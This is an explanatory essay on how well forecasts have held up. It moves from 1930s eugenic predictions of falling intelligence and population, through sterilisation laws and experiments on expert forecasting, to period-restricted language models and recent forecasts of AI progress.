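Measuring a fall in intelligence required testing comparable groups of children some years apart. Scotland had already run the first test on 1 June 1932, when its schools gave an intelligence test to 87,498 children born in 1921, about 95% of that age group at school. According to *An intelligent Scotland* (Deary, 2013), the test's original purpose was educational and grew out of an international conference on examinations. In 1945 Fraser Roberts suggested repeating the test to look for the "presumed decline of national intelligence".

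On 4 June 1947, 70,805 children born in 1936 took the same test that had been used in 1932. The maximum score was 76. Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1947* gives the average as 34.5 in 1932 and 36.7 in 1947. *Brain structural differences between 73- and 92-year olds matched for childhood intelligence*, a recent paper on ageing, adds the unrounded difference of 2.284 points to the older group's scores to make the two groups comparable. The rise is equivalent to about two IQ points, whereas Cattell's rate implied a fall of one and a half over the same fifteen years. With so many children, chance can't explain the rise.

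Cattell then checked his own forecast, which few forecasters of the period did. In 1949 he gave ten-year-olds in Leicester the same test he had used there thirteen years earlier. He had predicted that the average score would fall by about 1.3 points over that interval, but it rose by about 1.3.

His warning is unlikely to have prevented the decline. The Scottish children who took the 1947 test were born in 1936, the year before his book came out, and Britain never adopted the eugenicists' main remedy.

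The Scottish survey also found that children from large families still scored lower, the pattern that had caused the original worry. *A differential paradox* (Ramsden, 2007) describes the controversy that followed. Godfrey Thomson, the Edinburgh professor who had designed the test and chaired the 1947 survey, did not think the rise in scores ruled out a hereditary decline. As Deary explains, he suspected that scores had risen partly because the public was getting used to intelligence tests. His doubt was reasonable in 1949 but became less persuasive as scores kept rising for decades.

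Teasdale and Owen (2005) summarise the long rise in IQ scores in developed countries as about three to five points per decade. Psychologists call it the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who drew attention to it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* examines Danish men born between 1940 and 1980, whose scores rose alongside schooling (from a median of 9 years to 11) and height (from 175 to 180 centimetres). The spread of their scores also narrowed, from a standard deviation of 15 to 12.2. Together, schooling, height and family size account for 99.6% of the variation in average scores between birth years. This is weak evidence that they caused the rise, because any two things that change steadily for forty years will be closely correlated.

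Nobody knows exactly why scores rose. Krebs (2019), who works for an organisation that campaigns against lead, argues in *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence* that the Scottish children of 1947 had absorbed less lead than those of 1932. By the end of 1936 Scotland had built about 273,000 new working-class houses with newer plumbing, shipyards employed fewer people, and children were drinking more milk. The explanation is plausible but untested, because apparently nobody measured lead in either group.

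Higher scores don't necessarily mean that people became more intelligent in every sense. Taken literally, a rise of three points a decade would put the average person of a century ago at about 70 on today's scale, low enough for Cattell's contemporaries to have called them defective. Schooling and modern work probably taught people to handle the abstract puzzles in these tests. But Cattell had chosen test scores as his measure and predicted that they would fall.

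### Could a genetic decline be hidden?

The best defence of the eugenicists is that better schools, food and health could have raised test scores while the genes that help people score well slowly became less common. Recent DNA studies suggest that this may have happened on a small scale.

In 2017 researchers at deCODE Genetics in Iceland examined about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. They added up many genetic variants, each slightly more common in people with more schooling, and found that this total had fallen slightly each decade because people with more of the variants had fewer children. The measured fall was equal to about 0.04 IQ points per decade. The variants captured only part of the genetic influence on schooling, and the researchers estimated that the whole effect might be about 0.3 points per decade.

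| Estimate or measurement | IQ points per decade |
|---|---|
| Cattell's forecast, 1937 | −1 |
| *Intelligence and Fertility*, 1940 | About −0.5 |
| Leicester ten-year-olds, 1936 to 1949 | About +1 |
| Scottish eleven-year-olds, 1932 to 1947 | About +1.4 |
| Long rise in developed countries | +3 to +5 |
| Icelandic genetic variants, measured | −0.04 |
| Icelandic estimate for all relevant genes | −0.3 |

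If nothing else changed, the average would fall over 300 years by nine points at the larger Icelandic rate and by about one point at the smaller rate, compared with Cattell's thirty. Even the larger figure is uncertain, because genetic variants linked to schooling partly reflect the homes that parents provide, and the figure relies on a genetic tendency to stay at school as a measure of intelligence.

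The birth pattern behind the forecast is not universal either. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* (2023) cites a systematic review which found that the link between low ability and large families grew stronger in Western countries over the twentieth century. The review included a warning, much like Cattell's, of economic stagnation and civil instability if this continued. But the paper also cites Swedish records showing that, among men born between 1951 and 1967, those with higher ability scores had more children.

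In several countries, intelligence test scores have levelled off or fallen among people born since the 1970s, which has revived fears of hereditary decline. Norwegian economists tested the hereditary explanation by comparing brothers, and found that scores fell within families about as much as in the whole population. If scores were falling because less able parents had more children, the decline should not appear between brothers, so the cause must be mainly environmental.

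Penrose explained in 1949 why a hidden decline would matter so little. A slight improvement in the environment in one generation, he wrote, "could easily swamp any effect due to changes in gene frequency". This was after the 1947 survey, so it doesn't count as a forecast. The critics were right that nobody knew enough to predict a decline, but none of them seems to have predicted that scores would rise by several points every decade.

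### Forecasts of an empty country

In the 1930s population experts also expected Britain's population to shrink. Enid Charles, a statistician with little sympathy for eugenics, warned of this in *The Twilight of Parenthood* (1934) and published projections the following year. The most extreme assumed that birth and death rates would keep falling as they had been, and showed the population of England and Wales dropping from about 40 million to fewer than five million by 2035. A milder projection kept births at their 1933 rate and still showed the population falling by about half.

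England and Wales now have about 62 million people. Births rose from 580,000 in 1933 to 881,000 in 1947, fell, and rose again to 876,000 in 1964.

Charles's projections showed what would happen if certain rates continued, so she could fairly say that they were not predictions. But The Spectator reported in 1937 that she and three other leading experts agreed that Britain would have fewer and older people a generation later. The population did age, but it did not shrink. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because demographers were relying on the same measure, the net reproduction rate. This is the number of daughters a woman would have if the birth rates for women of each age in a single year applied throughout her life. In a depression, couples put off marrying and having children, which lowers the rate as much as if they never had those children.

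Extrapolating recent population growth would have produced a much better forecast. The population of England and Wales grew by about 5.5% between 1921 and 1931. Growth at that rate each decade would have given 49.4 million in 1971, close to the 48.7 million counted in that year's census.

The forecast may look better in future, because women in England and Wales now have about 1.4 children each on average, fewer than in 1933, and the population is growing mainly because of immigration. But Charles's extreme figure, a population below five million, is for 2035, and the population will not fall that far by then.

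### Sterilisation

Eugenicists failed to predict what would happen to intelligence, but they persuaded many governments to sterilise people. Indiana passed the first American law in 1907, and about thirty other states followed. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had classed as feeble-minded. The case rested partly on a forecast by the state's witnesses that she would have defective children. They also said that her baby daughter already seemed abnormal, but the daughter later made her school's honour roll before dying of an illness at eight. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California.

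Germany's sterilisation law took effect in January 1934 and drew partly on a model law by Harry Laughlin of Davenport's Eugenics Record Office. German doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under it, and the government later murdered many thousands of disabled patients. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, although historians disagree about how many freely consented.

Germany also provided a terrible test of the remedy. The psychiatrists E. Fuller Torrey and Robert Yolken estimated in 2010 that the Nazis had sterilised or killed at least 73% of the people in Germany who had schizophrenia. If the condition had depended mainly on affected parents having children, new cases should have become much rarer after the war, but their rate was unexpectedly high.

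In Britain the Eugenics Society's bill for voluntary sterilisation lost by 167 votes to 89 in July 1931. Bodmer and colleagues (2021), in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, stress that Fisher wanted the operation only for people who consented, and that he compared it to having a tooth out. Opponents in Parliament doubted whether people classed as mentally deficient could give informed consent. After the defeat the Society relied less on forecasts. Aylward and McGuire found that it began to publicise people like Mr H, a father of six with an inherited deformity of the hands and feet, who wanted the operation but couldn't afford it. Members of the Society's council paid for it.

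Alarm about heredity brought eugenic organisations money, members and influence. Davenport paid for the Eugenics Record Office with gifts from Mary Harriman, a railway magnate's widow, and then with support from the Carnegie Institution, which closed it in 1939. In Britain, during the First World War, when Fisher had no university post, the Eugenics Society paid him £100 a year plus train fares for about a quarter of his working time. He wrote some of his most important early papers in the Society's offices. In 1933 he became Professor of Eugenics at University College London.

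Fisher had helped to found Cambridge's eugenics society as an undergraduate, before anyone paid him, so self-interest doesn't explain his beliefs. Many of the doctors who attacked the 17% figure also had an interest in the matter, because they worked in the institutions that housed the people he wanted to sterilise. The Eugenics Society and the Nuffield Foundation funded the 1947 survey of Scottish children, which was a fair test of the Society's own forecast.

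## Experiments on how people predict

Cattell and Henderson answered different questions, so their records can't show which was the better forecaster. Experimenters avoid this problem by asking many people the same questions at once and recording the answers before anyone knows the outcome. They can then fairly compare experts with laymen, or confident people with unsure ones. Psychologists were already doing this in the 1930s, mostly with questions about politics.

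### Wishes and ambiguous events

In 1938 the psychologist Douglas McGregor, later well known for his theories of management, published a study of how much people's hopes shape their predictions. He had college students predict political and social events, and concluded that their wishes mattered mainly when the evidence was ambiguous and they cared about the outcome. When the evidence clearly pointed one way, most students expected that result whether they liked it or not.

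The pattern was strong in the 1932 presidential election, when Samuel Hayes asked voters whom they supported and who they thought would win. Among Roosevelt's supporters, 93% expected him to win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Roosevelt won 42 of the 48 states.

A survey like this can't show that hope caused the forecast. Hoover's supporters may have lived among other Hoover supporters and judged the country by their neighbours. In 1953 Francis Irwin avoided this problem by controlling what his subjects hoped for. He had students guess whether the next card from a small deck would be marked, and varied whether a marked card would gain or lose them a point. They predicted a marked card more often when it would gain them a point. But when Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu asked people for probabilities in 1995, they found hardly any such effect. Wishing may lead people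 to choose one answer when they have no better reason to choose, without much changing how likely they think it is.

Most interwar forecasters made unqualified statements, and many wrote about distant events that mattered a great deal to them. McGregor found that wishes influence predictions most under these conditions. Pupin's safe prophecy of a fair industrial democracy is an example. Wishes don't explain the forecasts of 600,000 bombing deaths in Britain, though, since hardly anyone there wanted them.

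Hadley Cantril, the psychologist who had studied radio with Allport, also published a study in 1938 in which he asked people in different occupations to predict social events. That April, Science News carried the headline *World War, Downfall of Nazis Predicted in Princeton Poll* (1938). The poll was probably Cantril's, since he worked at Princeton. Both events happened, but predicting a world war was not daring a month after Germany had annexed Austria. The headline gives no dates, and an undated prediction that a government will fall is almost certain to come true eventually.

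### Individuals and groups

Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick found a small advantage for expertise in a 1950 study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. They also found that people working alone got roughly half their predictions right, while groups got about two-thirds right.

Part of a group's advantage comes from the arithmetic of averaging. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 90%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. The average of their forecasts, 75%, has a squared error of 0.0625. If the event doesn't happen, their squared errors average 0.585, and the squared error for 75% is 0.5625. In both cases the averaged forecast's squared error is 0.0225 lower, and that difference depends only on how far apart the two forecasts were.

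Averaging therefore helps most when people disagree, and it doesn't correct a mistake they all share. Averaging the estimates of British departments that all used the Air Staff's casualty rate would not have corrected the error in that rate.

RAND's researchers later developed the Delphi method, in which people answer privately, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Private answers are supposed to stop the most senior or talkative person from swaying the rest. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) tested the method on eight groups of about twenty senior undergraduates and graduates. The groups answered 40 questions about the near future in two rounds, and the experimenters obtained satisfactory answers for 32.

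Their most useful result is that a group's stated confidence in its answers was related to accuracy, as was the amount of disagreement within the group. Both relationships were significantly stronger for predictions than for questions whose answers are in an almanac. Whether people gave a single number or a range made no significant difference.

This is some evidence that confidence can be informative, at least when the same group compares one of its answers with another. It doesn't show that confident people forecast better than doubtful ones. The questions were also short-range, so the participants had probably had plenty of practice at guessing about similar things, whereas Haldane had none at guessing about the year 2323.

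### Tetlock's twenty-year study

Tetlock ran by far the largest experiment on experts. Starting in the 1980s, he collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 people who worked on politics and economics. They averaged more than twelve years of experience, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), and some had access to classified information.

A typical question was whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Others were about defence spending, or which party would control a legislature after two more elections. The experts gave each possible answer a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. Tetlock also asked each of them about countries outside their speciality, so he could compare the same person's forecasts as an expert and as an educated outsider.

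He found hardly any difference between the two. Years of experience and access to secret information did not help either. Big Think quotes his best-known conclusion, that the experts did little better than "a dart-throwing chimpanzee", which means little better than giving every answer the same chance. Simple rules, such as assuming that the latest trend would continue, did better than the experts, and formal statistical models did better still.

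The comparison of Tetlock's experts to a dart-throwing chimpanzee has made their results sound worse than they were. Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, who had only short summaries of each country, and the experts easily beat them. Some knowledge of a country helped a good deal, but further specialisation added very little. Wise had found much the same among Americans who wrote about technology.

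The experts were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened. This adds little to the squared penalty. A forecaster who gives 0% to events that happen 15% of the time has an average penalty of 0.15, compared with 0.1275 for one who says 15%. But the mistake could be serious for anyone acting on the forecast, because a planner who hears that something is impossible won't prepare for it.

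Tetlock then found that the experts' accuracy depended on how they thought, and little on their political views or education. He used a questionnaire to separate "hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big theory, from "foxes", who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds. He took the names from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The hedgehogs did worse, and worst when they made long-term forecasts in their own speciality, where they knew enough to fit almost any event into their theory. The foxes were better calibrated, though they still did worse than the statistical models.

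Experts whom journalists often consulted were more overconfident than obscure ones. Fame may have made them bolder, but it's at least as likely that editors and producers prefer people who make bold claims and can explain them with a single idea. Either way, the public would have heard mostly from the worse forecasters.

This supports Luu's complaint about futurists with one big idea, but not his faith in deep knowledge. Among interwar writers, Cattell resembles a hedgehog because he built his forecast on differences in family size, although he also checked the forecast himself, as a fox would.

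### Five years, ten years and twenty-five

People often cite Tetlock's study as proof that nobody can predict events more than five years ahead. Tetlock encouraged this reading in a later book, where he wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". He added that there was no evidence that forecasters could predict "anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

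In research for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found that accuracy fell less than he had assumed from such statements. Tetlock's book compared forecasts of one or two years with what he called long-term forecasts, which mostly covered three to five years. Few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, and none of the twenty-five-year ones had. The study was therefore good evidence that accuracy falls somewhat within five years, but very weak evidence about accuracy beyond ten.

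Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, covered even shorter horizons, mostly one to six months. Ordinary volunteers did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. The best volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did much better than chance a year ahead, and were about as accurate as they were four months ahead. Muehlhauser thinks these results are at least compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but that extrapolates far beyond the data, which stop at about a year.

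In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues reported on some of the long forecasts. Experts had judged in 1988 and 1997 which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders than for nuclear weapons.

Early signs probably explain the difference between the two subjects. A country that wants a bomb usually has to spend years building reactors or enrichment plants first, and a specialist can follow that work. Few people in 1988 saw comparable signs that the Soviet Union would break into fifteen countries within four years. Gilfillan had relied on similar early signs when he argued that people could foresee the effects of inventions.

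This is the best evidence so far that experts can predict something useful 25 years ahead, but it is limited because Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose things that rarely change. Anyone who answered "no change" for every country would have been right most of the time, so a high score is less impressive than it looks. The specialists' lead over the generalists is more informative, since both groups answered the same questions.

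### From politics to technology

There is good reason to doubt that Tetlock's results apply to technology. In politics, one side's success prompts the other to change its methods, whereas engineers trying to make computers faster have no opponent trying to make them slower. Voters also regularly vote governments out. Muehlhauser points out that control of a legislature is hard to predict even one or two elections ahead, while some trends are stable for decades.

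Tetlock's questions also suited an experiment, because each had a deadline and past cases gave some idea of how often each answer occurred. Nobody in 1901 could have written such a question about what the aeroplane would do to cities. Forecasters then had to think of the possible answers as well as choose between them.

Some technological forecasters, such as Sarnoff, also had some power to bring about what they predicted, unlike the people in Tetlock's study who forecast elections in other countries.

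These objections apply best to forecasts that a device will exist. A technology's effect on society often depends on laws, elections and wars, the kinds of events Tetlock asked about. To predict in 1930 how radio would affect German politics, a forecaster had to predict who would be chancellor in 1933. So Tetlock's results probably apply better to forecasts of social consequences than to forecasts of inventions, though the interwar forecasts covered much longer periods than the ones he studied.

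### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have also recently begun trying to use language models to study what people could have foreseen. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. If that text stops at 1930, researchers can test how well the model predicts later events, using thousands of questions that nobody thought of asking at the time.

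An ordinary modern language model is unsuitable for these experiments because its training data includes the outcomes. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Language Model from 1913* that any apparent foresight could come from memorised outcomes. Instructing the model to write like someone from 1913 doesn't remove what it has learned about later events.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and legal cases from before 1931. They then took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how improbable each one was under the model. The measure, called surprise, adds up the improbability of the words in bits and divides by the length of the text. A 40-character description with a probability of one in 2⁶⁰ has 60 bits of surprise, or 1.5 bits per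 character.

Average surprise rose for events after 1930, most of all for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested their own model, trained on text up to 1913, on 2,344 events from Wikipedia. A modern model showed no such rise.

The model's surprise depends mainly on wording, so the curve is a poor measure of how foreseeable each decade was. A sentence about President Eisenhower would score as surprising because his name was obscure in 1930, even if a general in the White House was easy to imagine. A sentence about men landing on the Moon might score as fairly unsurprising because novelists had been writing such sentences for decades. Luo and colleagues used the measure only to check that their model's knowledge stopped at the intended date, and Levine and colleagues call their version an early attempt. To measure foresight,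 researchers would need to give the model alternative outcomes, as Tetlock did with human forecasters, and see which it assigned a higher probability.

The main flaw in the method is leakage, in which later text gets into the training material by accident. A library may list an old book under its original date even though a modern editor has added an introduction, or may file every volume of a journal under the year the journal began. Luo and colleagues found that journals misdated in this way had leaked information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 into their model for 1913.

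Levine and colleagues tried to filter out later documents, but an earlier version of their model correctly named Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The larger version also had some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If the model had learned a little about the 1930s and 1940s, events of those decades would score as less surprising than they should, which may partly explain why the curve rises most steeply in the 1950s.

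Luo and colleagues tested for leakage by asking several such models about later events. The 1930 model gave correct information about 0.9% of the 1,025 events after its cut-off, or about nine of them. This figure probably understates the leakage, because the model gave correct information about only 53% of the events before 1931, which its training data was meant to cover.

Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used a modern model to grade their model's answers during this training, and admit that it affected the result. Luo and colleagues were stricter, training their model on replies made up almost entirely of words from a single old passage, apart from common words such as "the".

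The old models are also rather weak. Machines have to transcribe old print, and they make so many errors that, in one test by Levine and colleagues, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from the raw transcriptions as from text that people had typed out. An intelligent person with the same library may therefore have been able to foresee an event that a model fails to predict. When a model does predict an event, researchers still have to rule out leakage. Even a perfect model would be limited to what people had published, which includes General Motors' assurances about leaded petrol but not the private letters in which Flinn and Hayhurst admitted their doubts.

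The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that, in conversation, the 1930 model treated a second world war as doubtful and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Because the model had learned some details of that war, its answer about the war is poor evidence of what a reader in 1930 would have expected.

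## What the record can and cannot say about AI forecasts

People who forecast AI today usually leave better records than interwar writers did. A panel member has to give a number and a date, and the organisers decide beforehand how to judge the answer. Because many people answer the same question, a scorer can compare their forecasts and measure their calibration. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the combined forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were consistently too high or too low.

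### How people forecast AI

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 of them. Together they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier the date had been 2060. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

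The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, asks AI specialists and superforecasters the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a US government forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

Other forecasters extend a trend. The research organisation METR measures how long skilled people take to do various software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, which it calls the model's 80% time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a mathematical model that uses METR's measurements to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

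Scenario writers describe a sequence of events. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is an imaginary history like the one Haldane attributed to his fictional undergraduate, but it predicts test scores and company revenues that anyone can check. Heads of AI companies mostly claim in public that something will happen by a certain date, and they seldom give a probability.

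AI systems also make forecasts now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems probably match the best human forecasters on its test. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that chance could easily explain. Both results come from short-horizon questions, so they are weak evidence about how well anyone can forecast 2050.

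### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

AI has mostly improved faster than people predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had predicted the slowest progress, AI experts had done better but still predicted too little, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd also checked his own August 2025 forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September 2026.

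AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In the December 2024 survey behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

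Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he didn't know whether this would last, he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected later gains in test scores to be smaller, but if a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

Todd's timing may exaggerate how far forecasters underestimated AI. He wrote in October 2026, when some forecasts for the end of the year had already proved too low but none could yet be shown to be too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by December, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies may still prove too high. He also had reason to favour this conclusion, since he had argued in March 2025 that human-level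 AI might well arrive by 2030. But the forecasting errors on mathematics are too large to be explained by his timing or his earlier view.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament avoids the timing problem because its organisers scored questions only once they knew the outcome. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions the organisers put to 169 experts and superforecasters. On four AI tests, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given it 24.6%. For example, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The squared penalties for those two forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, out of a maximum of 1.

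The results on climate technology make the AI experts' lead less impressive.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across the scored questions, the two groups did about equally well. AI experts may have understood their field better, or they may have had the usual optimism of specialists, which happened to be right about AI.

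Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the second rule.

The institute's newer panel has since become more optimistic about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Superforecasters, who had been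 the more sceptical group in 2022, gave a date of 2047.

The experts gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree this century, and 2050 is their median date if it does. Their forecast therefore implies about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, not 50%. Their other dates imply that the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The panel's experts also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

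### Company leaders and their critics

The leaded-petrol dispute suggests discounting forecasts by people who profit from being believed. Todd's results seem to contradict this, because the heads of AI companies had an obvious interest in predicting fast progress and were the most accurate. He thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

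AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record. Only one of the five predictions it had settled came true. The failures included claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and that AI would write 90% of code. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and marks a late success as a miss. If a company head promises something in six months and it takes twelve, the Ledger counts it as a failure, while Todd considers it a fairly good forecast.

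The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted the direction of progress well and its timing less well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. The scenario had AI progressing from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same progress would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029.

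Critics with nothing to gain from the companies' success weren't necessarily more accurate. Luu checked the claims of Ed Zitron, a widely cited sceptic, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been*. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that large technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

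Company leaders had an advantage in forecasting because they could see unreleased models. They also decided how much to spend on the next ones, so like Sarnoff they had some power to make their forecasts come true. Their timing was also lucky, since almost anyone with a motive to predict fast progress would have looked accurate while progress was speeding up.

General Motors and DuPont had inside knowledge too, but their forecast was about harm to other people. They controlled much of the research, and the harm took decades to measure. An AI company that exaggerates its forecast of next year's test scores will be found out when the scores are published. It therefore makes sense to discount interested parties' forecasts most when those parties control the evidence or the outcome won't be known for a long time. For AI companies, that applies more to forecasts about safety and employment than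 to those about test scores.

### Capabilities and consequences

Wise found that predictions of technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides a small test of whether this holds for AI. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast both AI test scores and events outside the laboratory.

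| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer-use tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
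| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted the test results fairly well, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and expected three times as much public concern as there was. This looks like Wise's pattern, but the evidence is weak. Revenue measures how far AI has spread more than its effects on people. The forecasters also foresaw 44% of the rise in revenue, not much less than the 57% they foresaw for the cybersecurity score. Public concern is therefore the only social consequence they clearly misjudged.

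Forecasts of AI use at work were also too low. In Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, the experts' median forecasts were that AI would assist 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Todd puts the actual figure for 2025 at 5.7%.

Forecasts about the whole economy have been more accurate so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and he reports that there has been none. But someone who knew nothing about AI could have made the same forecast by assuming that nothing would change.

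A bolder forecast about jobs failed. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI did learn to read many kinds of scan well, but hospitals still need radiologists, who also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has since conceded that he was wrong about the job.

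A large gain in capability can shrink before it reaches users, as it has in software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Programmers who used all three generations of tools recorded up to 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions for people to use). In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but people's total use of new apps did not.

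Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human work, such as checking the code. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human checking. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *Y* is finished software, *C* is code and *H* is human work, and all three start at 1. The power of −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If *C* rises by 180% to 2.8 while *H* stays the same, *Y* rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited code, *Y* would rise to only 1.26.

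The study measured what happened and did not score anyone's forecast, so it can't show that consequences are harder to predict. It does show how wrong a forecaster could be if they assumed that finished software would grow as fast as coding activity. That gap may narrow if AI takes over more of the checking. Demirer and colleagues did not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the pattern might differ.

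AI forecasters have so far predicted advances in capabilities and growth in use too late, and effects on jobs and public opinion at about the right time or too early. Moving every AI forecast earlier in response to the surprises in mathematics would probably make the forecasts about jobs and public opinion worse.

### Whether the interwar lesson carries over

There is a good argument that the consequences of AI will again be harder to forecast than the technology itself, because the reasons for the difficulty have little to do with the particular machine. Before AI can replace a radiologist, a company has to build a program that works, hospitals have to buy it, and regulators, insurers and patients have to accept it. Each step adds uncertainty, and engineers have little special knowledge of the later ones.

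Forecasters can still share a mistake without noticing it. British departments all multiplied bomb tonnage by the same casualty rate. METR's time horizon now appears in Todd's forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's questions and the AI Futures Project's model. If success on METR's tasks stopped being a good guide to useful work, all three could be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would make the error harder to spot.

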